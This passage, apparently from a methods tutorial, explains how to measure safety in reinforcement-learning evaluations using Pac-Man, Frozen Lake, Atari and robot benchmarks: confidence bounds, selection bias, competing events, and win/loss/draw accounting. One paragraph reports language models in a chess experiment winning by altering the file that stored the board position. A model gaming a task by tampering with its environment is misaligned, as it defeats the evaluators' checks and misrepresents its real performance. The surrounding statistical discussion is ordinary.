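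An evaluator can also use the rule to plan how many games to run. Showing that violations happen in fewer than 0.1% of games requires about 3,000 games without a violation. If one violation occurs, the evaluator needs about 4,750 games in total.

### Estimating rare violations

Setting an upper limit on the probability of a rare violation takes far fewer games than estimating the probability itself. The rolling wheel described earlier fails about once in 2,100 runs of 300 steps. Estimating that probability to within a tenth of its value, at 95% confidence, would take about 800,000 runs. Two techniques reduce this number by keeping the simulation near failure more of the time.

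*Importance sampling* changes the game's probabilities so that violations happen more often, then gives each violation less weight to compensate. Suppose a robot on Frozen Lake falls into a hole only if it slips the same way three times in a row, and each of these slips has probability 1/12. The chance of a fall is 1/1,728, so 10,000 ordinary games would contain about six falls, and the standard error would be 42% of the estimate.

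If the robot slips with probability 1/2 in the simulation, it falls in one game out of eight. Each slip is six times as likely as in the real game, so each fall counts as 1/6 × 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/216. The average is still correct, at 1/8 × 1/216 = 1/1,728. With about 1,250 falls in 10,000 games, the standard error is 2.6% of the estimate.

The evaluator has to know the game's probabilities and be able to change them. Poorly chosen changes can make one kind of loss more common but another rarer. Few losses of the second kind will then turn up, and the estimated loss rate will usually be too low, with no sign of the error in the results.

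*Importance splitting* restarts games from dangerous positions without changing the probabilities. In Pac-Man, the evaluator might define the first stage before a loss as a ghost within six steps and the second as a ghost within two. Suppose 10% of games reach the first stage, 5% of games restarted from there reach the second, and 20% of games restarted from the second end in a loss. The probability of a loss is then 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.1%. If the evaluator used 1,000 games to estimate each percentage, about 100 would reach the first stage, 50 would reach the second, and 200 would end in a loss. Playing 3,000 full games instead would produce about three losses.

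Splitting requires a simulator that can save and restore a position. It works best when the stages match how much danger the player is in, and distance to the nearest ghost may be a poor predictor of encirclement. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2024) uses a related idea for training, saving positions where a policy does badly and starting new training games there.

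The Pac-Man policies in the earlier sections lose often enough that counting ordinary games works well. Neither technique is worth using until violations become rare.

### Comparing Pac-Man players on 100 games each

Chakraborty and colleagues ran each version of their tree search on 100 games, so the 90% and 71% given earlier, for exact advice and a network's advice on the first move, represent 90 and 71 safe games. A third version used the network's advice throughout the search tree and won 87 games. Every win is a safe game, so at least 87% of its games were safe.

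The standard error of a difference between two policies is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

| Comparison | Difference | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 against 87 | 3 points | 4.5 points | −6 to 12 points |
| 90 against 71 | 19 points | 5.4 points | 8 to 30 points |

The first difference is well within the noise, so we can't tell from these games whether exact advice is safer than network advice used throughout the tree or equally safe. The second difference is real, because two equally safe policies would differ by that much only about once in a thousand such comparisons.

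Some people instead check whether the two separate intervals overlap, which is too strict a test. For example, scores of 85 and 72 out of 100 have overlapping intervals, but their difference is more than twice its standard error.

Reliably detecting a true gap of 3 points would take about 1,800 games per version. The search with exact advice takes about 17 seconds per move, so 1,800 games of roughly 100 moves each would take more than a month on one processor. The learned safety network takes 3 milliseconds per move. Its moves in 18,445 full-length games would take less than five hours, so a learned policy could be tested on many more than the customary 100 games.

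The number of games behind the individual networks' safety scores is not stated. If it was also 100, two equally safe players would show a gap as large as the 12 points between the expert (70%) and the best network (58%) about 8% of the time. The 40-point gap between that network and the one trained on random positions (18%) would still be far too large to attribute to chance. The networks from the last two training rounds scored 58% and 57%, and each would need about 19,000 games before a 1-point difference reached the margin of error.

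### Results that look good because someone chose them

All these calculations assume that the evaluator didn't use the results to decide which games to count. Playing until the interval is narrow enough breaks this assumption. A policy that stays safe in 80% of games has a 64% chance of starting with two safe games. The normal interval then has zero width, so an evaluator who checks after every game would stop and report 100%. PyDSMC's published stopping points are all multiples of 1,000 episodes, which avoids this extreme case. But Budde and colleagues warn that stopping this way is unsound in general, even with Clopper-Pearson intervals.

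An evaluator who keeps recalculating ordinary 95% intervals will eventually get one that misses the true value, and may stop there. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) found this kind of mistake in most earlier work on estimating the probabilities in an unknown decision process. They compare it to repeating an experiment until the result looks right.

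A *confidence sequence* lets the evaluator stop testing at any time. It is a series of intervals, and there is a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value, however long the test goes on. One method that uses confidence sequences needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best method for the same task.

A simpler remedy is to test in two steps, as Budde and colleagues describe. The evaluator assigns part of the allowed error probability to a small first batch, then uses the confidence interval from that batch to choose the size of the second. If the first batch shows that violations happen in at most 5% of games, about 2,500 more games can estimate the rate to within 1 percentage point, compared with 9,700 when nothing is known in advance.

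Choosing the best version of a policy causes a similar bias. Training usually saves many versions, called *checkpoints*. Suppose ten checkpoints each stay safe in 58% of games, and someone tests each on 100 games and reports the best score. That score will average about 66%, purely by luck. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on new games removes the bias.

The Pac-Man network's 58% was also the best of several rounds, but choosing the best round can't have raised the figure much. The rounds before and after it scored 56% and 57%, so the average of all three is 57%.

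Leaving out failed training runs has a larger effect. Gros, Müller and colleagues estimated each policy's chance of reaching the goal to within 1 percentage point at 95% confidence, but they averaged only over policies that reached the goal at least once. If half the training runs fail and the other half produce policies that reach the goal in 80% of games, this average is 80%, but a newly trained policy would reach the goal in 40% of games on average.

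### Training curves and repeated training runs

Many papers report no separate test games, only a *training curve* of results collected while the policy was still learning. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues compared the average reward on such curves with the average reward in separate test games run after every training step, using a racing game and a grid game. The two curves mostly lay outside each other's 95% intervals. The training curve also peaked at a different time, and the policy at that peak was well below the best available. They found cases where the curves agreed, but only rarely and after looking for them.

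This is partly because policies make random moves during training to explore. Suppose a policy that never loses on its own makes 5% of its moves at random, and each random move has a 3% chance of being fatal. In 300 steps it makes about 15 random moves, so only about 63% of its training games would be safe. The curve also averages over recent versions of the policy, which may have been better or worse than the current one.

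Training is also random, so its result varies with the *seed*, the number that sets the network's starting weights and the random choices made during training. More test games can't reduce this variation. If the safe fraction has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across seeds, an average over ten seeds has a standard error of about 3 points, even with a million games per seed.

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) dealt with most of these problems in one protocol. They trained every method with the same ten seeds, used ten episodes at a time to choose one checkpoint per seed, and then played 1,000 episodes with each chosen policy. For each method, they reported the safe fraction over all 10,000 episodes and the worst seed's score.

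Choosing a checkpoint on ten episodes is crude, since a policy that stays safe in 80% of episodes has an 11% chance of staying safe in all ten. A bad choice means a worse policy, but the 1,000 later episodes still give a fair estimate of its safety.

The experiments used two simulated tasks. In one, a vehicle follows a winding path that leaves its lane. The episode is safe if the vehicle stays in the lane and keeps its heading within limits for 400 steps. In the other, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) flies a loop whose top is above a ceiling, and it must stay below the ceiling for 106 steps. The first four methods in the table discourage violations during training, and the last four also check or correct each action during play.

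| Method | Lane: all episodes | Lane: worst seed | Quadrotor: all episodes | Quadrotor: worst seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small penalty for violations | 1.8% | 0% | 47.3% | 0% |
| Large penalty for violations | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0% | 58.6% | 0% |
| CPO | 64.2% | 0% | 70.0% | 0% |
| CBF-RL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MPS | 97.8% | 96.8% | 100% | 100% |
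| PS2, hand-designed backup | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PS2, learned backup | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

SAC-Lagrangian's 30.0% in the lane task depends heavily on which seeds were used. When Yun and colleagues averaged the middle half of the ten seeds' scores, they got 16.7%, with a 95% interval from 0% to 66.7%. Treating the 10,000 episodes as independent would ignore this variation between seeds and give a margin of error of only about 0.9 points. Someone who trained a single policy with this method could have reported a very different score.

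The worst seed's score also needs careful reading because it is the lowest of ten noisy scores. If all ten MPS policies were safe in 97.8% of lane episodes, the lowest score would still be about 97% on average. The observed 96.8% is therefore weak evidence that any MPS policy is less safe than the others.

Each policy played 1,000 episodes, so by the rule of three, a perfect score puts the upper limit on its rate of unsafe episodes at 0.3%. Pooling all 10,000 episodes doesn't lower the limit for each policy to 0.03%. The pooled quadrotor episodes are also less informative than their number suggests, because all ten policies started from the same 1,000 positions. The simulated motion has no randomness, so the starting position determines how an episode goes for a given policy.

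The rule of three applies to training runs too, though with only ten runs the exact formula is better. If all ten seeds produce policies with no violations, the chance that the next training run produces a policy with violations in the same test could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. For PS2, a mathematical proof rules this out as long as its model of the vehicle is correct. The large-penalty method has no such proof. It had no unsafe episodes with any of the ten seeds in the lane task, but had a few with the quadrotor.

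## Staying safe compared with winning

A test with 10,000 games can measure the safe fraction to within a percentage point without showing whether the policy ever won a game. The win rate shows that, but it doesn't distinguish running out of time from being caught by a ghost.

### Wins, losses and draws

Suppose that losing is the only violation and that the game stops at the first win or loss. Every game is then a win, a loss or a draw. If *w*, *l* and *d* are the shares of each,

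w + l + d = 1, so safe fraction = 1 − l = w + d.

The safe fraction is therefore never below the win rate, and the gap between them is the share of draws. (This no longer holds if a policy can commit a violation and still win, as in some games in the next section.)

A longer horizon can only turn draws into wins or losses, so in a given batch of games the safe fraction never rises and the win rate never falls as the horizon grows. At any longer horizon, both lie between *w* and *w* + *d*. Once no draws are left, the two are equal and extra time can't change either.

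A made-up game shows them converging. At every step, the player has a 1% chance of winning and a 0.1% chance of losing.

| Horizon | Wins | Losses | Draws | Safe fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 38.6% | 3.9% | 57.5% | 96.1% |
| 100 steps | 60.8% | 6.1% | 33.1% | 93.9% |
| 300 steps | 87.6% | 8.8% | 3.6% | 91.2% |
| 1,000 steps | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0.0% | 90.9% |

Wins are ten times as likely as losses at every step, so ten games in eleven end in a win if there is enough time.

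In Frozen Lake, the best policy won 93% of games, both with a 1,000-step limit and with unlimited time. Its safe fraction at 1,000 steps is between 93% and 100%, depending on how many of the other games were draws. Some draws may be permanent, because the random layouts can block every path to the target. No policy can win on such a layout, so all policies tie for best at reaching the target, including those that fall into a hole.

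The lower a policy's win rate, the less it narrows down the safe fraction. Chakraborty and colleagues also tested a network that imitates the best policy, which won 81% of its games; a tree search, which won 77%; and a network that imitates the tree search, which won 69%. From the win rate alone, the last network's safe fraction could be anywhere from 69% to 100%.

### How far apart they can be

The Pac-Man experiments of Busatto-Gaston and colleagues include a much wider gap. Their tree search looked up to 10 steps ahead, and they tried two ways of guiding it. *Selection advice* keeps only moves that guarantee safety for the next 3 steps however the ghosts move, or all moves if none do. *Simulation advice* limits the random continuations used to judge a new position to those in which no ghost catches Pac-Man.

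The table gives results against four random ghosts, with the usual 25 pills and 300-step limit on both grids. The small grid is the 9 × 21 maze from earlier sections, and the large one is 27 × 28.

| Grid | Player | Wins | Losses | Draws | Safe fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Plain search | 17% | 59% | 24% | 41% |
| Small | Search with selection advice | 25% | 54% | 21% | 46% |
| Small | Search with simulation advice | 71% | 29% | 0% | 71% |
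| Small | Search with both | 85% | 15% | 0% | 85% |
| Small | Human players | 44% | 56% | 0% | 44% |
| Large | Plain search | 1% | 10% | 89% | 90% |
| Large | Search with both | 95% | 5% | 0% | 95% |

On the large grid, plain search stayed safe in 90 of 100 games but won only one. It ate about 15 of the 25 pills on average and usually ran out of time. Guided search won 95 games. The two players' win rates differ by 94 points, but their safe fractions differ by only 5, which could be due to chance with 100 games per player.

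Plain search's 90% also depends on the length limit. If its 89 drawn games had continued, the safe fraction could have ended anywhere between 1% and 90%. Guided search had no draws, so its 95% would have stayed the same with any longer limit.

On the small grid, the human players and plain search were about equally safe, at 44% and 41%, but the humans won more than twice as often. All the human games ended before the limit.

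Guided search takes about three times as long per move as plain search, so part of its advantage could have come from extra computing. To check this, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues gave plain search three times as long on the small grid, and it won 26% of its games, still far below guided search's 85%. They also report that simulation advice greatly reduces the number of steps Pac-Man needs to win, which explains why the draws disappeared.

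### Standing still

A policy can stay safe without winning. The Minigrid network from the previous section had no collisions in its test episodes, so its measured safe fraction was 100%, but it reached the goal in only 49% of them. Gros and colleagues concluded that the network often stood still until the 144-step limit.

The other figures support this. Episodes lasted 112 steps on average. If the 51% that failed all lasted the full 144 steps, the successful ones averaged about 79. Reaching the goal at step 79 earns a reward of about 0.51, and 49% of 0.51 is 0.25, which matches the measured average reward.

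Gros and colleagues count a collision only when the network moves onto an occupied cell, so a network can avoid collisions by never moving. The training penalties encouraged this, since the network lost 1 point for a collision and none for running out of time.

Standing still is not safe in every environment. Researchers who test robots in crowds usually report success, collision and timeout rates, which correspond to wins, losses and draws. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025), for example, gives the robot 50 seconds to reach its goal. In *TASC* (2026), a simulated robot among ten pedestrians succeeded in 78.8% of episodes and collided with a pedestrian in 17.4%. The researchers then added a rule that stopped the robot whenever a collision was less than 2 seconds away. Collisions rose to 30.9% because pedestrians walked into the stopped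 robot. Timeouts rose to 14.0%, and the robot succeeded less often.

*HiCrowd* (2026) adds a direct measure of this behaviour, "freezing frequency", which is the percentage of time steps in which the robot's speed drops to zero. This would help distinguish a robot that ran out of time because it stopped from one that was moving but took too long.

### Winning ends the danger

Draws make policies look better on safety than on winning. Winning also raises the safe fraction, because no ghost can catch Pac-Man after he eats the last pill.

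Chakraborty gives a full breakdown of results for a player that ignores the food, following the same rule as the 70% expert from earlier sections. The player won 5% of its games, lost 30% and drew 65%, so in nearly all of its safe games it was still dodging ghosts at step 300.

The tree searches in Chakraborty's thesis used the same maze and limit. All four versions in the next table use simulation advice, but they differ in whether they also filter moves with the exact 8-step safety advice or with the network that imitates it.

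| Safety advice on moves | Wins | Losses | Draws | Safe fraction | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% | 1% | 56% | 9.0 s |
| Exact, first move only | 90% | 9% | 1% | 91% | 17.4 s |
| Network, first move only | 71% | 29% | 0% | 71% | 9.6 s |
| Network, throughout the tree | 87% | 13% | 0% | 87% | 9.8 s |

The 2023 paper by Chakraborty and colleagues describes the 90% and 71% as "safety", but the thesis correctly calls them wins. The 90% that earlier sections gave for exact advice is a win rate. The safe fraction is 91% because it also includes the one draw. The difference is small here, but it could be large for a policy with many draws.

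The search with exact advice lost only 9% of its games compared with the expert's 30%, probably in part because it finished sooner. The length of the games helps to show how large that part is. The thesis doesn't list it, but it follows from the scoring rules in the first section:

average steps = 10 × average pills eaten + 500 × (w − l) − average score.

For the search with exact advice, this is 243.9 + 405 − 512.1, or about 137 steps. Dividing the losses by the total number of steps gives a loss rate.

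| Player on the small grid | Wins | Safe fraction | Average steps per game | Losses per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0% | 0% | 22 | 46 |
| Human players | 44% | 44% | 71 | 7.9 |
| Search with simulation advice only | 55% | 56% | 97 | 4.5 |
| Search with simulation advice and network advice throughout | 87% | 87% | 103 | 1.3 |
| Safety-only expert | 5% | 70% | 247 | 1.2 |
| Search with exact advice only | 36% | 75% | 227 | 1.1 |
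| Search with simulation advice and exact advice | 90% | 91% | 137 | 0.7 |

The search that used network advice throughout lost about as often per step as the safety-only expert. But it stayed safe in 87% of games, compared with the expert's 70%, because its games were less than half as long. An evaluator who saw only the safe fractions might conclude that the search was much better at avoiding ghosts.

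This effect also undermines the conversion from a safe fraction to a violation rate in the section on horizons, because that conversion assumes every game lasts 300 steps. For the expert, the conversion gives 1.2 losses per 1,000 steps, the same as the direct count, because few of the expert's games ended in an early win. For the search with both exact and simulation advice, it gives 0.3, less than half the measured 0.7.

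Finishing quickly may matter as much for safety as learning to avoid ghosts. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a second network to imitate a complete player, the search that won 87% of its games. After five rounds of training, this network won 64% of its games, so it stayed safe in at least that many. The network trained only on safety scores stayed safe in 58%. The 6-point gap could be chance, but training on safety alone brought no visible advantage in safety.

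### Shorter games or better play?

The search with exact and simulation advice improved on the expert only partly because its games were shorter. If it had run the expert's risk per step for 137 steps, it would have lost about 17 games in 100, but it lost 9. By this estimate, shorter games prevented 13 losses per 100 games and safer play prevented 8.

Doing the calculation in the other order gives a different answer. If the expert's games had still lasted 247 steps but its risk per step had matched the search's, it would have lost about 16 games. Safer play would then have prevented 14 losses and shorter games 7. Neither order is more correct, because the two effects multiply.

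The counts are also small. If the two players had the same risk per step, the search would still have had 9 or fewer of their 39 combined losses about 7% of the time. The true difference in risk per step could therefore be zero, large, or anywhere in between.

More games would fix that problem, but not the more basic one that both calculations treat every step as equally dangerous, even though the players face different situations. The expert wanders when no ghost is near. The search heads for the food, which may take it past ghosts, though it also scores positions higher when they are further from ghosts. Near the end of a game, it may have to cross the maze for a single pill. An average over all steps can't show how each player would cope in the other's situations.

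A direct test would let play continue after the last pill, so that the search and the expert both face the ghosts for 300 steps. The search would need a way to choose moves once the food ran out, such as the expert's rule. If it still lost far fewer games than the expert, the shorter games could not explain the difference. Chakraborty doesn't report such a test.

### Counting losses by time

When games differ in length, the simplest remedy is to report losses per 1,000 steps. On the large grid, the same calculation gives average lengths of 286 steps for plain search and 174 for guided search. Their loss rates are almost the same, at 0.35 and 0.29 per 1,000 steps, and guided search's big advantage there was in finishing games.

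Average episode length should never be used alone, though. *Controllable Crowd Generation through World-Model Planning* (2026) notes that, for its robots, a short episode can mean a quick success or an early failure. The random Pac-Man player had the shortest games in the table because it always lost.

Medical researchers have studied the same problem in drug trials. A patient who dies of an illness can no longer develop a side effect, just as a Pac-Man that has won can no longer lose. Researchers call an event that prevents another a *competing event*.

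*Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of handling competing events across 17 trials and 186 kinds of side effect. One common method, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, treats a patient with a competing event as a dropout, and standard survival software can do the same with games that Pac-Man has won. In these trials, the Kaplan-Meier estimate overstated the risk of a side effect by a factor of about 1.2 on average and 5 at most.

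The same mistake in the made-up game above would put the chance of losing within 300 steps at 1 − 0.999<sup>300</sup>, or 26%, when the true figure is 8.8%. For the search with exact and simulation advice, a constant rate of 0.66 losses per 1,000 steps gives 18%, twice the fraction of games it actually lost. Using such a figure to estimate the risk if winning didn't end the game requires assuming that the games already won would have been as dangerous as the others.

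The remedy that Rufibach and colleagues recommend is the *Aalen-Johansen estimate*, which tracks both kinds of event. Let U(t) be the share of games still undecided after step *t*. At step *t* + 1, some of these end in a loss and some in a win:

- losses so far increase by U(t) × the chance that an undecided game is lost at that step
- wins so far increase by U(t) × the chance that an undecided game is won at that step

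Plotting both totals gives two rising curves, and the remainder is the share of draws. If every game runs until it is decided or reaches the horizon, these totals are just the counted shares of losses and wins. The full method is useful when an evaluator has to stop some games early, for example because a search takes 17 seconds per move.

The curves would show whether the search lost fewer games than the expert from the start or only once it began to win. Dividing the new losses at each step by the number of undecided games would also give the risk of losing among those games, which the safe fraction doesn't show.

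The safe fraction is one minus the loss curve. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* warns that such a figure is not the chance of having had no event of either kind, because it includes people who had the competing event first. In Pac-Man, the competing event is a win, so the safe fraction includes games already won. The share of games still in progress can therefore be close to zero while the safe fraction is 91%.

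Robot researchers sometimes plot only the success curve. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, timed four robot policies as they moved objects between bins. An item lost outside the workspace counts as never finished, so the curve levels off below 100%, and the gap is the rate of unrecoverable failures. A timeout counts as a task that might still have succeeded, on the grounds that "the policy was working when we stopped watching it". That is reasonable for a slow robot but would be wrong for the Minigrid network, which could have stood still indefinitely.

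Arkhangelskiy also found that the top-ranked policy depended on the metric. One policy ranked third by average time but first by its chance of finishing a task faster than a human operator.

### Choosing between the measures

In Pac-Man, the safer search also won less often. The search with exact advice alone was safe in 75% of games and won 36%. With simulation advice alone, it was safe in 56% and won 55%. Both differences are 19 points, too large to be due to chance.

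Which player is better depends on how bad a loss is. Suppose a win adds 1 point, a draw adds 0, and a loss subtracts *c* points. Over 100 games, the first player scores 36 − 25*c* and the second scores 55 − 44*c*. These scores are equal when *c* = 1, so the first player is better if a loss hurts more than a win helps, and the second is better if it hurts less.

Pac-Man's scoring gives safety and winning equal weight, at 500 points each. The first player averaged 29 points and the second 154. Almost all of this difference comes from the first player's longer games, in which it lost an extra 130 points for steps taken. Comparing scores would therefore have favoured speed while seeming to weigh safety against success.

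The safe fraction is the right measure when the job lasts for a fixed time and the main concern is whether a violation happens during it, as when a robot shares a corridor with people for an hour. It also suits a component responsible only for safety, although a network that will advise a search should be tested inside that search too. The safety network scored 58% on its own, but the search scored 71% or 87% with its advice.

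The win rate is a better measure than the safe fraction when an unfinished job is a failure. If someone can start again after a loss or a draw, the number of losses per win is even more informative, since it shows how much harm is done for each finished job. On the large grid, plain search had ten losses for its single win, while guided search had one loss for every 19 wins. The first ratio is very rough because it is based on only one win, but the two ratios differ far more than the safe fractions, which were 90% and 95%.

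When a machine starts a new game as soon as the last one ends, losses per 1,000 steps measure how often it loses over a day. The human players and plain search on the small grid had almost the same safe fraction, but the humans lost 7.9 times per 1,000 steps and plain search 3.4 times. If both played continuously for a day at the same speed, the humans would lose more than twice as often and win about six times as often.

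If an evaluator publishes the numbers of wins, losses and draws, along with the horizon and the average game length, readers can calculate any of these measures themselves.

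## Violations that do not end the game

In the Pac-Man experiments, the game ends when a ghost touches Pac-Man, so no game can contain both a violation and a win. In many other games and most robot tasks, a violation need not end the episode. If Pac-Man had three lives and losing one counted as a violation, a game in which he lost two and still cleared the maze would be both unsafe and a win.

The safe fraction can therefore fall below the win rate, which could not happen when every violation was a loss. A game can also contain many violations, but it lowers the safe fraction no more than a game with one.

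Some unsafe wins break rules that an evaluator might not think to write down. In early 2025, Palisade Research had language models play chess against a much stronger chess program, on a computer where the models could run commands. Some models tried to win by altering the file that stored the position of the pieces, and some attempts worked. A game won this way counts as a success in the win rate, and it also counts as safe in the safe fraction unless the evaluator defined tampering as a violation beforehand.

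### Safety rules for Atari games

*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) gives 43 safety rules for about 30 Atari console games. Some rules forbid losing a life. Others are specific to a particular game. In Assault the gun must not overheat, in Double Dunk the player must not step off the court, and in Bowling every throw must be a strike. Play often continues after a violation.

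The evaluation covered seven policies, trained with five of the best-known reinforcement learning methods of the time. The games and policies were deterministic, so the only variation came from making the player wait for 0 to 29 steps at the start. The resulting 30 episodes were all the possible ones for a given policy and game in this set-up, so the share of safe episodes has no sampling error, although a different way of varying the start could change it.

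Only 72 of the 301 combinations of policy and rule (24%) had no violations in 30 games. All seven policies broke the same 24 rules at least once, and only four rules were never broken. The paper concludes that most policies obey most of the rules most of the time, but this doesn't fit its finding that no training method reached an overall safety score of 50%.

In most combinations, either all 30 games were safe or none were. A very strict rule can make the safe fraction useless for ranking policies. If one throw without a strike makes a whole game of Bowling unsafe, a good policy and a terrible one may both have a safe fraction of 0%.

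Policies with more safe games also tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.69. Giacobbe and colleagues added a shield that checked 5 steps ahead to reduce violations. For the two policies they examined in detail, it removed every violation of the rules that a player can obey by reacting within the last ten frames. Yet the shielded policies earned only slightly more reward. The correlation therefore probably reflects skill, since a policy that plays well scores more and breaks fewer rules. Avoiding violations adds little to the score, which would explain why training for reward doesn't eliminate them.

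The shield did not improve safety under many of the other rules. One of the two policies had no safe games under 26 of the 43 rules, with or without the shield. In Bowling, the mistake that makes a ball miss every pin happens hundreds of frames before the miss, too early for a 5-step look-ahead to detect the violation.

### Crossing success with safety

When a policy can win unsafely, an evaluator has to record success and safety together for each episode. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *SafeStage* for robot arms that follow written instructions. They built 97 simulated tasks, each with a direct but dangerous way to finish and at least one safe way. In one task, a bottle stands on a coffee can that the robot has to move onto a plate. If the robot moves the can straight away, the bottle falls, but the can still reaches the plate.

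For episode *i*, let S<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, and let V<sub>i</sub> be 1 if there is a violation and 0 otherwise. Averaging over all episodes gives four rates:

- success rate: the average of S<sub>i</sub>
- violation rate: the average of V<sub>i</sub>
- safe success rate: the average of S<sub>i</sub>(1 − V<sub>i</sub>)
- unsafe success rate: the average of S<sub>i</sub>V<sub>i</sub>

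The safe fraction is one minus the violation rate, and the safe and unsafe success rates add up to the success rate. The table shows the results for four policies with ordinary instructions, pooled over 11,640 episodes. The two rates for failed episodes were calculated from the published rates by subtraction.

| | No violation | Violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 9.8% | 23.9% | 33.7% |
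| Task failed | 20.5% | 45.8% | 66.3% |
| Total | 30.3% | 69.7% | 100% |

The safe fraction is 30%, but in about two-thirds of those safe episodes the task was not completed. Of the completed tasks, 71% involved a violation. That figure would probably be lower for ordinary household tasks, because every SafeStage task contains a trap.

Publishing only the success rate and the violation rate would have hidden most of this. If *s* is the success rate and *v* is the violation rate, the unsafe success rate can be anywhere from *s* + *v* − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) to the smaller of *s* and *v*. Here, the range is 3.4% to 33.7%.

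Failed episodes had violations about as often as completed ones, at 69%, so success might seem to have nothing to do with safety. But this is an average over tasks with opposite patterns:

| When the danger arises | Completed tasks with a violation | Failed tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the robot moves the object | 87% | 94% |
| While it moves the object | 51% | 77% |
| After it puts the object in place | 84% | 35% |

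In the last group of tasks, a robot that never puts the object down is unlikely to leave it somewhere dangerous, so failing the task makes a violation less likely. These tasks also show why it matters when evaluation ends, since a violation can occur after the robot completes the task. The simulation runs for five more seconds after completion to catch events such as an orange rolling off its plate. In the Pac-Man maze, winning ends the danger, so evaluation can stop there without missing a violation.

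GR00T N1.7, a robot policy from Nvidia, had the lowest violation rate in the last group, at 39%, but it completed only 11% of all tasks. Luo and colleagues suspect that it rarely got far enough to put anything down, so it may have looked safe because it did little, like the idle Minigrid network.

Luo and colleagues therefore use the safe success rate as their main measure. A policy cannot raise this score by doing nothing, but the score does not distinguish between kinds of failure. A policy that completes 10% of tasks safely and stands still in the rest scores the same as one that completes 10% safely and knocks something over in the rest.

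The unsafe success rate can also mislead when used alone. When the instructions spelled out the hazard, this rate fell from 23.9% to 16.1%, mainly because the robots succeeded less often. The safe success rate also fell, from 9.8% to 5.9%, and the violation rate rose slightly, to 71.6%.

### Comparing policies with the same score

If better players also tend to be safer, a new training method may look safer only because it produces better players. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) therefore compare policies that earn about the same total reward, or *return*.

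Lim and colleagues' main test is CartPole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. The policy earns 1 point per step, up to 500. The episode ends early if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves its track. They count a tilt of more than 9 degrees as unsafe, so a policy can let the pole tilt past 9 degrees, recover and still earn the full 500 points.

The comparison takes three steps:

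1. Measure each policy's return and its largest pole angle after every 100 training episodes.
2. Sort these results into groups with similar returns.
3. Within each group, compare the average largest angle for each training method.

Among policies with the full return of 500, those trained with the new method had the smallest average angle. Conservative Q-learning, a rival method, also had small angles in several settings, but its returns were poor. Without grouping policies by return, it could have appeared to be one of the safest methods.

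A drawback of the grouping is that some groups contain no results for some methods, and others may contain very few. An average angle also can't replace the safe fraction. Two episodes with largest angles of 2 and 10 degrees have the same average as two episodes whose largest angles are both 6 degrees, but only the first pair includes a violation.

The same approach would work for Pac-Man networks. An evaluator could compare the safe fractions of networks that all win about 60% of their games, and any difference would come from how they behave in the games they don't win.

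### What a yes-or-no verdict hides

Suppose two policies each play 100 games and commit ten violations. Policy A commits one violation in each of ten games, and policy B commits all ten in a single game.

| | Violations per game, on average | Safe fraction | Violations per unsafe game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.1 | 90% | 1 |
| Policy B | 0.1 | 99% | 10 |

The columns are linked by

average violations per game = (1 − safe fraction) × average violations per unsafe game.

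Which policy is better depends on the harm that violations do. If each violation breaks one plate, both policies break ten plates, and the average number of violations per episode is the right measure. If the first violation in an episode ruins the whole job, A ruins ten jobs and B ruins one, so the fraction of safe episodes is the better measure.

Every unsafe game has at least one violation, so the share of unsafe games can't be larger than the average number of violations per game. An average of 0.1 means that at least 90% of games are safe, but if the average is 1 or more, every game could contain a violation.

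In much research on safe reinforcement learning, the designer assigns points to unsafe behaviour, often 1 per unsafe step, and requires the average total per episode to stay below a limit. At 1 point per step and a limit of 25 points, a policy can take 20 unsafe steps in every episode and still meet the limit, even though its safe fraction is 0%.

### Size, duration and clustering

Researchers who limit costs in this way use "violation" to mean going over the limit. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report how often this happens during training, the average size of the violations and the average cost. In the simulated task CarPush, they trained policies with the same learning algorithm but two ways of adjusting the penalty for unsafe behaviour. Changing the method reduced the violation rate by about a tenth, from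 52% to 47%, and the average size of the violations by 60%, from 7.25 to 2.88.

The average costs of 28.4 and 21.6 are also closer together than the magnitudes. In an average cost, periods when a policy was well under the limit can offset periods when it was far over.

Violations can differ in duration even when their total cost is the same. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) give an example in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* with two paths around a forbidden zone, where each step inside the zone adds 1 to the total cost. The two totals are similar, but one path stays inside for 8 steps in a row, while the other never stays inside for more than 3.

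One way to measure how long violations last is to divide the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length. If the longest run is 8 steps in a 50-step episode, the score is 0.16. The highest score in each batch of episodes is then averaged over many batches.

Dividing by episode length can make a policy that finishes quickly look worse, because the same 8-step run scores 0.4 in a 20-step episode but less in a longer one. Because the highest value in each batch is used, larger batches tend to score higher even if the policy is the same, so the batches should be equal in size.

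Eckel and colleagues argue that one long violation does more harm than a few short ones. That seems right for a heating system that lets a room get too cold, but wrong for a robot that bumps into people, where three separate bumps may be worse than one long contact.

Violations can also cluster. Suppose 30 steps in a run of 3,000 are unsafe. The overall rate is 1% however they are spaced, but the highest rate over any 100 consecutive steps is 1% if they are evenly spaced and 30% if they all fall within one 100-step stretch.

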